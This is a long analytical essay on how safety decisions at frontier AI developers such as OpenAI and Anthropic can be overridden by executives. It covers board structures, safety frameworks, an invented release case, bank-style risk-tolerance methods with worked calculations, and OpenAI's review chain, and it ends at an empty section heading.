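# Board-level risk frameworks and the override of safety decisions at frontier AI developers

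## Who makes safety decisions at an AI developer, and what counts as an override

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The abilities that make their models useful, such as writing software or planning laboratory work, could also help someone break into a power grid or make a biological weapon. Since 2023 these companies have published rules on the precautions required for particular abilities. The companies wrote the rules, and mostly their own executives and directors apply them.

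A safety decision is a decision to delay, restrict, pause or add safeguards to a model because of the harm it could do. It nearly always hurts the company's sales or its position against a rival. Someone overrides a safety decision or recommendation when they reject it, bypass it, or nullify it by changing the rule, the measurement or the people behind it. How easily that can happen depends first on who holds power in the company.

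### Boards, owners and control

The shareholders who own a company elect a board of directors to oversee it. The board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, and is legally responsible for that oversight. Most directors have other jobs and meet only a few times a year, so they depend heavily on what executives tell them. A board can delegate part of its work to a committee of a few directors who look closely at one subject, such as the accounts or, for a board risk committee, the company's risks.

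OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form in which directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic cites whether to deploy a particular AI system as an example of a decision in which its board may weigh both. The legal form does not determine who picks the directors, so both companies added another layer of control.

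The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When this structure took effect in October 2025, the foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the foundation keeps the power to appoint directors as long as it holds a special class of stock. All but one of the foundation's directors also took seats on the company's board, though OpenAI undertook to move a second one off it within a year. The foundation also has a large financial stake in the company it oversees, worth about $167 billion in shares and share rights at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion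 in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

Anthropic divides control between a trust and the company's seven co-founders. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, trustees with no financial interest in the company elect a majority of the board. The co-founders together hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, so public investors cannot outvote them on those matters. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors outright and shareholders elect three. The trust's majority therefore depends on a seventh director, whom it nominates but whose appointment or removal needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control.

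The other large developers are part of bigger companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Meta's laboratory is a division of Meta, and xAI is part of SpaceX, so the parent company's board must also oversee many other businesses.

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its undisputed right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make the dismissal hold. The board had concluded that he had not been "consistently candid". Investors including Microsoft pressed the board, and a week later Altman was back and new directors were arriving, according to Board Agenda, a corporate governance magazine. The board's stated reason was Altman's candour rather than the danger of any model, so this was not clearly an overridden safety decision. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard professor whose analysis the magazine reported, saw it as a case of "amoral drift", a term from the economists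 Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales for the way the profit motive gradually weakens governance built to contain it. He knew of no corporate design that had prevented such drift.

### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by that December. Nine gave conditions for holding back a release, eight gave conditions for halting development, and all twelve had a provision for updating the framework. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but a California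 statute, Senate Bill 53, now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it.

Most frameworks use two thresholds in sequence, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The first, a capability threshold, describes an ability that could enable severe harm if the company released the model without extra safeguards. Once a model reaches it, the company adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining, or residual, risk is low enough for release or further training. A model that reaches OpenAI's "High" capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches its "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

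Experiments can show fairly directly whether a model has a given capability, but judging residual risk depends much more on discretion. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon requires them to "appropriately mitigate" it. Two honest reviewers could read the same test results and disagree about whether the safeguards meet such a standard. Commercial interests can probably influence this judgment most easily.

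### One decision, from test to board

A hypothetical developer plans to release a model on 1 March. Its testers disable the model's refusals of dangerous questions so that they can see its full capabilities. They then measure how much the model helps people with basic scientific training plan the production of a known pathogen, compared with similar people who have only a search engine. The model helps enough to cross the company's capability threshold for biology.

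Engineers add filters that block dangerous requests, and the company hires outsiders to get past them. The outsiders succeed in 6 of 100 attempts. On 15 February an internal review group of senior safety and security staff reads both results and writes a recommendation to delay the release by four weeks, repair the filters, test again, and release only if fewer than 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. OpenAI's standing group of this kind is its Safety Advisory Group. The recommendation goes to the chief executive, who decides. A summary goes to the board's risk committee, which at some developers has powers beyond asking questions. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that OpenAI's committee may halt a release even where the framework's thresholds would allow it.

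The directors receive a one- or two-page summary of weeks of testing, and the executive whose decision they are checking has usually helped write it.

### Five kinds of override

Suppose the model goes out on 1 March with its filters unrepaired. This can come about in five ways.

The plainest override is rejecting the recommendation. The chief executive reads it, considers 6 successes in 100 tolerable and approves the release. This override is the easiest to find afterwards because the recommendation and the decision are both in writing and contradict each other.

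The company might instead skip the review. The product team calls the release a "limited preview" for selected customers, a category for which the company has never required a full review, and ships it before the review group gets the test results. The group never writes a recommendation, so nobody has to reject one.

A company can also change the rule. On 20 February the developer publishes a new edition of its framework that limits the biology threshold to models that help trained experts. The model helps beginners but adds little for experts, so it now falls below the threshold, and the company can truthfully announce that it has followed its framework.

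A developer can change the measurement without changing the wording of the rule. The testers rerun the biology trial, but let the comparison group use rival chatbots as well as a search engine. The comparison group does better, the gap narrows, and the model no longer crosses the threshold, although its capabilities have not changed. The choice of baseline is unsettled in real frameworks. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as METR quotes it, fixes the comparison at the tools available in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum says such fixed baselines can hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also warns that a baseline that moves with the market can let risk rise gradually, which it calls "risk creep".

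Last, the company can remove or weaken the people who object. On 18 February it transfers the head of the review group and two members to other work. Their replacements look at the same results and recommend release. Cutting the group's staff or its access to the model can have the same effect more slowly. This is probably the hardest override to detect from documents, because the final recommendation and the final decision agree.

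### Telling an override from a change of mind

An executive who rejects safety staff's advice may be right, so "override" describes what happened to a recommendation, not whether the outcome was good. An override differs from a justified change of mind, in which the people who made the recommendation examine new evidence about the harm, under the same rule and an equally demanding test, and then withdraw or amend the recommendation.

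In the invented case, the engineers could repair the filters in ten days. If the same outsiders then tried new attacks and succeeded in fewer than 1 attempt in 100, and the review group agreed to a 1 March release, the company would have dropped the four-week delay without overriding anyone. If the only new fact had been a rival's launch date, the evidence about harm would not have changed, and releasing on 1 March against the group's advice would have been an override.

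An outsider could tell these cases apart from a fairly short record:

- the dated recommendation in the reviewers' own words, with the test results and the threshold they relied on;
- any later evidence, with its date and the name of whoever produced it, and the reviewers' written reply to it;
- the name of the person who decided, and the reasons that person gave at the time;
- every version of the rule and the test in force between the first result and the release;
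- the membership of the review group over the same period, and a log of all releases, including those the company treated as minor.

Much depends on when a company makes a change. A company that amended its biology threshold a year before the model existed has a much better claim to good faith than one that did so five days after a bad result. Companies also have sound reasons to replace tests, for instance when a model has seen the questions in training. The remedy in that case is to run the old and new tests on the same model and report both results.

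Such a record has limits. Executives who know that outsiders will read their reasons will write them with those readers in mind. Detailed results from biology tests may be too dangerous to publish, so an auditor or a public official might have to read them instead. At present, outsiders can find changes to the rule by comparing successive editions of a framework, but most of the other items stay inside the company unless it chooses to release them.

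### Commercial pressure in late 2026

The four-week delay in the example costs money, and recent disclosures give some idea of how much a delay could cost a real company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, roughly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. The Journal attributed much of the shortfall to a slow start for GPT-6.2. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 10% the next trading day. OpenAI was also trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having earlier sought $30 billion or more at $1.4 trillion. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. Even so, an executive asked to approve a delay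 in these conditions would expect investors to see it as a second disappointment.

Anthropic faces different pressures. It closed its first public share offering on 20 November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). A separate $26 billion private placement brought in firms including Google and Microsoft, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts computing commitments more broadly and arrives at roughly $800 billion. He also gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, and at that pace the leases alone equal about six years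 of sales. Such commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly, and new models are the main source of growth.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion even before the offering, so a month's delay would not threaten its survival. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that public shareholders cannot vote the founders out, and that Anthropic warns them in its prospectus that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. But the people who decide also have a personal financial stake. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had about 245 million shares in September, according to the table in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those shares are worth some $20 billion at the offering price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their financial motive but does not remove it.

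Any one company can do less about a rival's release date. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same business customers, and both have cut prices. In the week of OpenAI's revenue report, shares in the Chinese developer MiniMax rose by almost half after it released a well-reviewed model. A developer that waits four weeks may lose customers to a competitor, and the dangerous capability may reach the market anyway. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting this logic, in that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does too.

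## Setting the level of risk a developer will accept

In the invented case, the chief executive could call 6 successful attacks in 100 tolerable because nobody had written down beforehand what the company would tolerate. A risk tolerance is the highest level of a stated risk that an organisation will accept, ideally expressed as the probability of a harm of a given size. Directors can quickly agree on a figure such as "one attack in ten thousand years", but engineers cannot test a model against it, so someone has to turn it into limits that they can test. Bank regulators worked on that problem after the financial crisis of 2008.

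### Risk appetite at a bank

The main guidance is the Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators internationally, and it wrote the principles mainly for institutions whose failure could damage the wider financial system. They rest on four terms:

- Risk capacity is the most risk a bank can take before it breaches its legal minimums of capital and cash, exceeds what its systems and staff can manage, or fails its obligations to depositors and others.
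- Risk appetite is the amount of risk, within that capacity, that the bank is willing to take to carry out its business plan.
- Risk limits divide the appetite among business lines and kinds of risk, in quantities that managers can measure.
- The risk profile is the bank's actual exposure at a given moment.

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and the law requires it to keep $6 billion. Its risk capacity is $4 billion, the amount it can lose before it breaks the law. Its board sets a lower risk appetite, deciding that losses in a severe recession should not exceed $2 billion, and assigns $1.5 billion of that to mortgages and $0.5 billion to trading. If the trading desk's estimated recession loss reaches $0.6 billion, the desk has breached its limit, even though the bank as a whole is well below its capacity. Managers could let the desk take more risk without changing the bank's overall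 appetite by shrinking the mortgage book.

The Financial Stability Board avoids the term "risk tolerance" because authors use it with slightly different meanings. Its term "risk appetite" is close in meaning to what writers on AI usually call "risk tolerance".

The principles require the board to approve the risk appetite statement. Some boards only "receive" or "note" it, and the Financial Stability Board observes that these boards tend to understand it less well. Supervisors should check board minutes for evidence that directors did more than rubber-stamp management's proposal. Limits should not be "overly complicated, ambiguous, or subjective", and a bank that consults industry benchmarks should not base its limits strictly on those of its peers.

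Most of this could apply to an AI developer, but capacity is harder to apply. A bank's losses fall first on its own capital, so its accounts show roughly how much it can bear. If someone used a model to start an epidemic, nearly all of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so the developer's accounts would not show how many deaths are tolerable. The tolerance has to be based on a judgement about what society will accept.

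### From a tolerance to a working limit

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, give the most detailed proposal for setting the level of risk an AI developer will accept. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that also rates developers' safety frameworks. Under their method, a developer sets a risk tolerance, models how harm could happen, sets pairs of measurable thresholds, and then chooses safeguards.

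They would prefer that a company state its risk tolerance as probability times severity over a period, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage. If severity is hard to quantify, the company can describe a scenario in words and attach a probability to it. One of their examples allows at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

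Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance for AI through a democratically legitimate process, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. As of early 2025, no regulator had set such a figure for AI and no developer had explicitly set one for itself. Until a regulator does, Campos and colleagues want each developer to set and document its own tolerance, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. The developer can then treat the tolerance as a budget and divide it among capabilities, much as a bank divides its risk appetite among business lines. A developer that concentrates on coding, for example, might allot a larger share to the risk of cyberattacks.

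The next step is a risk model, which breaks the path from an AI model to a real harm into steps and estimates the probability of each. Nuclear engineers do something similar when they trace forward from an initial fault to its consequences and backward from a disaster to its possible causes. For AI, experts have to do much of the estimating. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others'. The survey might ask which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company rose by ten percentage points. Those tasks then become a test whose score corresponds to a level of real-world risk, unlike the scores of most AI benchmarks.

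A score on such a test is a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for the level of risk. The most important indicators measure a model's capabilities, so a capability threshold is one kind of threshold on a key risk indicator. Other indicators track conditions outside the company, such as how much criminals already use language models.

Each threshold on a risk indicator is paired with a minimum value for a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. Control indicators can cover containment (how hard the model is to steal), deployment (how often users get past the safeguards), or assurance (positive evidence that a model able to cause serious harm will not do so). Campos and colleagues note that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance method that gave strong guarantees for large language models.

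Fixing any two of the risk tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, must have security at the third level of a published scale. This pairing is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

The company chooses its safeguards only after working out how much protection it needs, which makes it harder to declare existing safeguards good enough. In a related distinction, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reserves the term "risk mitigation" for measures that make harm less likely or less severe, not for accepting a risk or passing it to someone else. Campos and colleagues say a developer that cannot reach the required control threshold must stop development until it can. They add that few safeguards exist against the most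 serious risks, so in practice a developer can mostly adjust only how capable its model is.

They also recommend doing most of this work before the final training run begins. A developer can use earlier models to forecast which thresholds the new one will probably cross, and can prepare the safeguards before it has a release date to meet.

### A worked example

The hypothetical developer from the previous section could use this method on its biology model. Its board sets a tolerance of 0.0001 expected biological attacks a year, or one every 10,000 years, counting only attacks that kill at least 1,000 people.

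The company's experts estimate that 20 groups a year will make a serious attempt, and that each would have a 0.1% chance of success with unrestricted help from the model. For simplicity, we assume they would have no chance without it. Multiplying 20 by 0.001 gives 0.02 expected events a year, or one every fifty years. This rate is 200 times the tolerance of 0.0001 a year. To meet the tolerance, the safeguards can let through at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.02, or 0.5%, of the attempts, so they must stop at least 99.5%.

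In general, if T is the tolerance, N the number of attempts a year and p the chance that an unrestricted attempt succeeds, then:

required share of attempts stopped = 1 − T ÷ (N × p)

The original filters, which outsiders defeated in 6 of 100 attempts, would leave 0.0012 expected events a year, twelve times the tolerance. The review group had asked for fewer than 1 successful attempt in 100, but a rate of 1 in 100 would still leave twice the risk the board had agreed to accept.

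Suppose someone revises the number of serious attempts from 20 a year to 2. The expected number of events without safeguards falls to 0.002, and the safeguards need to stop only 95%. Raising the tolerance tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, would have relaxed the requirement by the same amount. Directors would notice a proposal to accept ten times as much risk, just as they would probably notice a request to raise a limit after a breach. But a revised estimate of how many people attempt biological attacks might sit in a technical appendix, where they could miss it.

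The chance of success has the same effect as the number of attempts, and the two uncertainties multiply:

| Attempts a year | Chance of success with unrestricted help | Expected events a year without safeguards | Share the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 0.2 | 99.95% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.002 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.0002 | 50% |

A board that approves the tolerance but never sees the risk model controls only part of the limit. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group approves the company's threat models, which describe how severe harm could come about. A lower risk estimate may be correct, for example if the company has obtained police records showing that most suspected attempts were hoaxes. As with any change of mind, the question is whether the company lowered the estimate because of new evidence about the harm or because of a release date.

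The estimate also determines how much testing the company must do. If the true success rate against the filters were 0.5%, about 600 independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time. The testers would therefore need roughly 600 straight failures to claim, with 95% confidence, that the filters stop at least 99.5% of attempts. To claim with the same confidence that the filters stop at least 95% of attempts, they would need about 60. The 100 attempts in the invented case could not have shown that the filters met the board's tolerance.

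Testers also have to account for repeated attempts, because a determined group will not give up after one refusal. If each try has a 0.5% chance of getting past the filters and the group makes ten independent tries, it gets through about 5% of the time, and the expected number of events rises to roughly ten times the tolerance. The control indicator should therefore count whole campaigns by persistent attackers, although these are much slower and more expensive to simulate than single requests.

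### What developers publish

Developers' frameworks specify how large a harm must be to count in much more detail than how probable a harm the developers will accept. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The beta edition gave the same range of economic damage but described casualties only as "many individuals".

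OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold than its Preparedness Framework. It covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, whereas the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. An attack that killed 500 people and injured few others would exceed the *Frontier Governance Framework*'s threshold for deaths but fall short of the Preparedness Framework's. The Preparedness Framework's threshold for economic damage is at least a hundred times higher.

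These figures cover only the severity of harm, and a risk tolerance also needs a probability. For that, the Preparedness Framework has only the phrase "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described that edition as having stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. The framework does set out a fairly demanding process. Staff must list the ways in which the harm could occur, match safeguards to each, choose a measure and an efficacy threshold for every safeguard, and assess the risk that remains. The efficacy thresholds serve as control indicators, though the framework does not call them that. But the framework does not derive them from an accepted probability of harm, so an outsider cannot tell whether a safeguard should stop 95% of attacks or 99.5%. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, made the same complaint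 about the safeguards against misuse, calling it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

The Safety Advisory Group also weighs the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A bank following the Financial Stability Board's guidance could consult its peers too, but it would still have its own risk appetite statement to refer to.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to setting a real risk tolerance. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. It accepts residual risk that falls within "acceptable levels" after a safety margin, and records its reasons and what could make them fail. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out, which adds a useful margin of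 caution. But the sections on accepting risk don't specify what probability of harm is acceptable.

This vagueness matters more now that OpenAI's models have reached the top of its scale. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with "Critical" cyber capabilities until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at that level, so the company had to decide which safeguards would be enough. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the framework was under revision and that new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. With overhead that large, a slightly looser reading of "sufficiently" could save a great deal of money. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)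 added safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, and a review before a model moves to each new stage. At each stage, the company asks whether its combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI assessment, provides the best comparison of the other large developers. It quotes the framework editions it examined, and the rows below for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on those quotations.

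| Framework | Harm it describes | Wording on the risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Within "acceptable levels" |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Catastrophic harm | Attackers "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause it |
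| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm" | No explicit acceptance criteria for misaligned models |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | Reduced to "moderate levels" |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | May shut a system down if risks are "material and unjustifiable" |

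None of the wording in the last column contains a probability. Some of it may be out of date, because Anthropic released version 3 of its policy in February 2026, after Stelling and colleagues had finished, so their findings cannot show whether Anthropic now states a number. Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025, and its announcement referred to expected harm "at severe scale" (Google DeepMind, 2025), a phrase that specifies neither a number of victims nor a probability.

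### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues turned the method of Campos and co-authors into 65 weighted criteria and applied them to twelve companies' frameworks. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, where 10% meant that the framework barely acknowledged the practice, 50% meant a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% meant an exemplary one. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed every result.

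The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The assessors calculated that a company matching the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

A company that combined the best practices of the different developers would score 75% on risk governance but only 39% on risk analysis, which includes setting a risk tolerance. On the questions about defining a tolerance, Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%.

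Within these low totals, some companies scored much higher for describing harms than for limiting their probability. Meta earned 75% for describing outcomes that it must prevent, and OpenAI and xAI earned at least 50% on the same criterion. No company expressed its tolerance in its framework as a combination of severity and probability, and the highest score for that was 10%. Nearly every company scored zero for explaining how it had chosen its tolerance, including whether it had sought outside guidance.

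The later steps of the method show the same gap. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds on risk indicators, and most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". None gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for explaining why its safeguards matched the capabilities that triggered them, but no company showed that the match would keep residual risk below a stated tolerance.

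SaferAI scored the companies against its own proposal, so a low total partly reflects that a company has not adopted SaferAI's method. SaferAI discloses that it also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Other raters ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, at 21% against 20%, because they counted only commitments written in the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a commitment existed and could not judge its quality, so a company could earn full marks for publishing a risk tolerance that most people would find reckless.

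The finding about probability is more reliable than the rankings because it does not depend on how anyone weighted the criteria. One published figure from any of the twelve companies would have disproved it.

### Whether to put a number on it

The first argument against numerical tolerances is that there is too little data to check risk estimates against. Aviation regulators can use a long record of flights and component failures, but nobody has a comparable record of mass-casualty attacks carried out with the help of an AI model. If the true rate were 0.3 attacks a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of a decade without one, so a decade without an attack would barely rule out a rate 3,000 times the tolerance in the worked example. Developers would also have replaced their models many times by then, so the record would cover systems that nobody used any more.

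Without such a record, the figures come from expert judgement, and multiplying several uncertain judgements can make the result look far more exact than it is. In the worked example, modest disagreements about two inputs moved the required safeguard from 50% to 99.95%. An executive who wanted to release the model could find defensible assumptions under which the existing filters passed. A written tolerance might then do harm, because "within tolerance" would sound like a measurement to a director reading a two-page summary.

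Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given set of safeguards keeps risk below a tolerance, and that the field still does not understand in detail how the harms would occur. Stelling and colleagues suggest that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Supporters of numerical risk tolerances reply that a developer cannot avoid the judgement by leaving out the number. A company that releases a model once outsiders defeat its filters in fewer than 1 attempt in 100 has accepted some probability of disaster, whether or not anyone has calculated it. Campos and colleagues argue that developers already set a tolerance implicitly through the safeguards they choose, but that most outsiders cannot tell what it is. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit tolerance gives people a reference point for seeing when a company weakens its standards. OpenAI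 also says that it already makes the necessary estimates for three kinds of risk, so it is hard to argue that they are impossible to make.

I think the reply is right about the judgement, and the objection is right about proof. 

A figure based on expert guesses cannot show that a model is safe, but it can show what a company has agreed to and give others something definite to dispute. Campos and co-authors, for example, suggest an illustrative limit of 10% on the yearly chance of damage to critical infrastructure. A developer that stayed exactly at that limit for ten years would have about a 65% chance of at least one such event. Many readers would find that far too high, but they could not make this calculation from wording such as "sufficiently minimize".

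A developer could avoid some of the false precision by giving its board a range for each estimate and setting its safeguards by the pessimistic end. In the worked example, that would mean stopping 99.95% of attempts. If the filters could not manage it, the company would have to hold the model back or find better evidence about the number of attempts and their chance of success. However, a pessimistic guess could keep a useful and fairly safe model off the market for months. Even when a bank cannot estimate a range for a risk, the Financial Stability Board expects it to set limits that it can check through qualitative assessment. The AI equivalent might be to describe a scenario, put a rough upper bound on its probability, and list the findings that would oblige the board to reconsider it.

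## Who can overrule a safety recommendation

Once a board has set a risk tolerance, someone has to apply it to the test results. At the largest developers, this is nearly always an executive. Safety staff advise the executive, who makes the decision. Directors can step in if they learn of the decision in time and are willing to act.

### The chain of decision at OpenAI

OpenAI describes its procedure in an appendix to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, which appears to be the latest edition published by the end of November 2026. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In late September the company was still working on a document to codify its new training practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make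 training AI models safer*. Until a replacement appears, the 2025 appendix is the best public account of who decides.

The first body in the chain is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The chief executive or a designee appoints all its members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the chief executive can renew, and the chair makes the final decisions within the group. The appendix contains no protection against early removal by the chief executive.

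For each release that the framework covers, the group receives a Capabilities Report, which presents the test results, and a Safeguards Report, which covers the possible harms, the protections and the residual risk. The group can ask for deeper testing or an outside expert's opinion before it decides. It also decides whether a borderline product needs a review, which would make it harder to avoid one by calling a release a "limited preview", as the product team did in the invented case.

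The group then recommends release, more testing, or stronger safeguards and different release conditions. OpenAI asks it to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk of severe harm.

The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk. That person can reject the group's advice, and can decide without waiting for it, because the appendix expressly denies the group any power to "filibuster". This rule is sensible, because an advisory group that could hold up a release by not finishing its work would have a veto that nobody had given it. But it also means that reviewers who need another week of testing cannot insist on having it.

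In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, and the safety department began reporting to Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for both research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that combining safety with research would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development and product design. He may well be right, but an executive who answers for both also has to settle conflicts between them before anyone outside the department hears of them. Glaese publicly defended holding research back that August, saying that staff could not proceed with their workloads until these met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

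### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The committee was led by directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). For its first few months, Altman therefore helped lead the committee that oversaw his own decisions. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that he left it that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs the committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and also covers the company that the foundation controls.

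Accounts of the committee's power differ. Under the 2025 appendix, it has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports from the chief executive, while the board may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". Two months earlier, in a paper for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee itself had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Transformer's account of the October 2025 restructuring also says the committee can halt a release. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) goes further and says it has "final authority" over new models.

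All of this is consistent if the committee can stop a release but does not have to approve one. The difference is large for a company under commercial pressure. Under OpenAI's procedure, a release would go ahead if the committee were too busy or too poorly informed to act, whereas it would be held up if it needed the committee's approval.

In the invented case, the review group recommends a four-week delay on 15 February. Suppose the chief executive rejects the advice on 20 February. The committee then has nine days to learn of the disagreement, obtain the test results, meet, and decide to stop a launch that customers and investors are waiting for. The appendix sets no deadline for telling the committee about a rejected recommendation and does not require a vote on it. A short rule could fix this by holding the release until the committee has voted whenever the chief executive rejects advice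 to delay.

OpenAI's more recent wording is no firmer. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its decisions about whether protections are sufficient at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. The 2025 framework has the group review every covered release, so "may" could mean that OpenAI is weakening this requirement. OpenAI could also have chosen the word because the new process covers research and internal use, where the older one required fewer reviews.

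According to the Frontier Governance Framework, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the company's models in the European Union, oversee the risks that EU law calls systemic. The framework refers readers to the same 2025 appendix for details of how OpenAI decides on releases, but it does not explain what happens if these directors and the chief executive disagree.

Outsiders would have trouble discovering an override at any of these steps. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each category of dangerous capability and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where necessary. It does not promise to publish what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. Employees can request a summary of the recommendation, so they could find out that the chief executive had rejected it, but a customer or journalist would learn this only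 if an employee told them.

### What Paul Christiano's appointment changed

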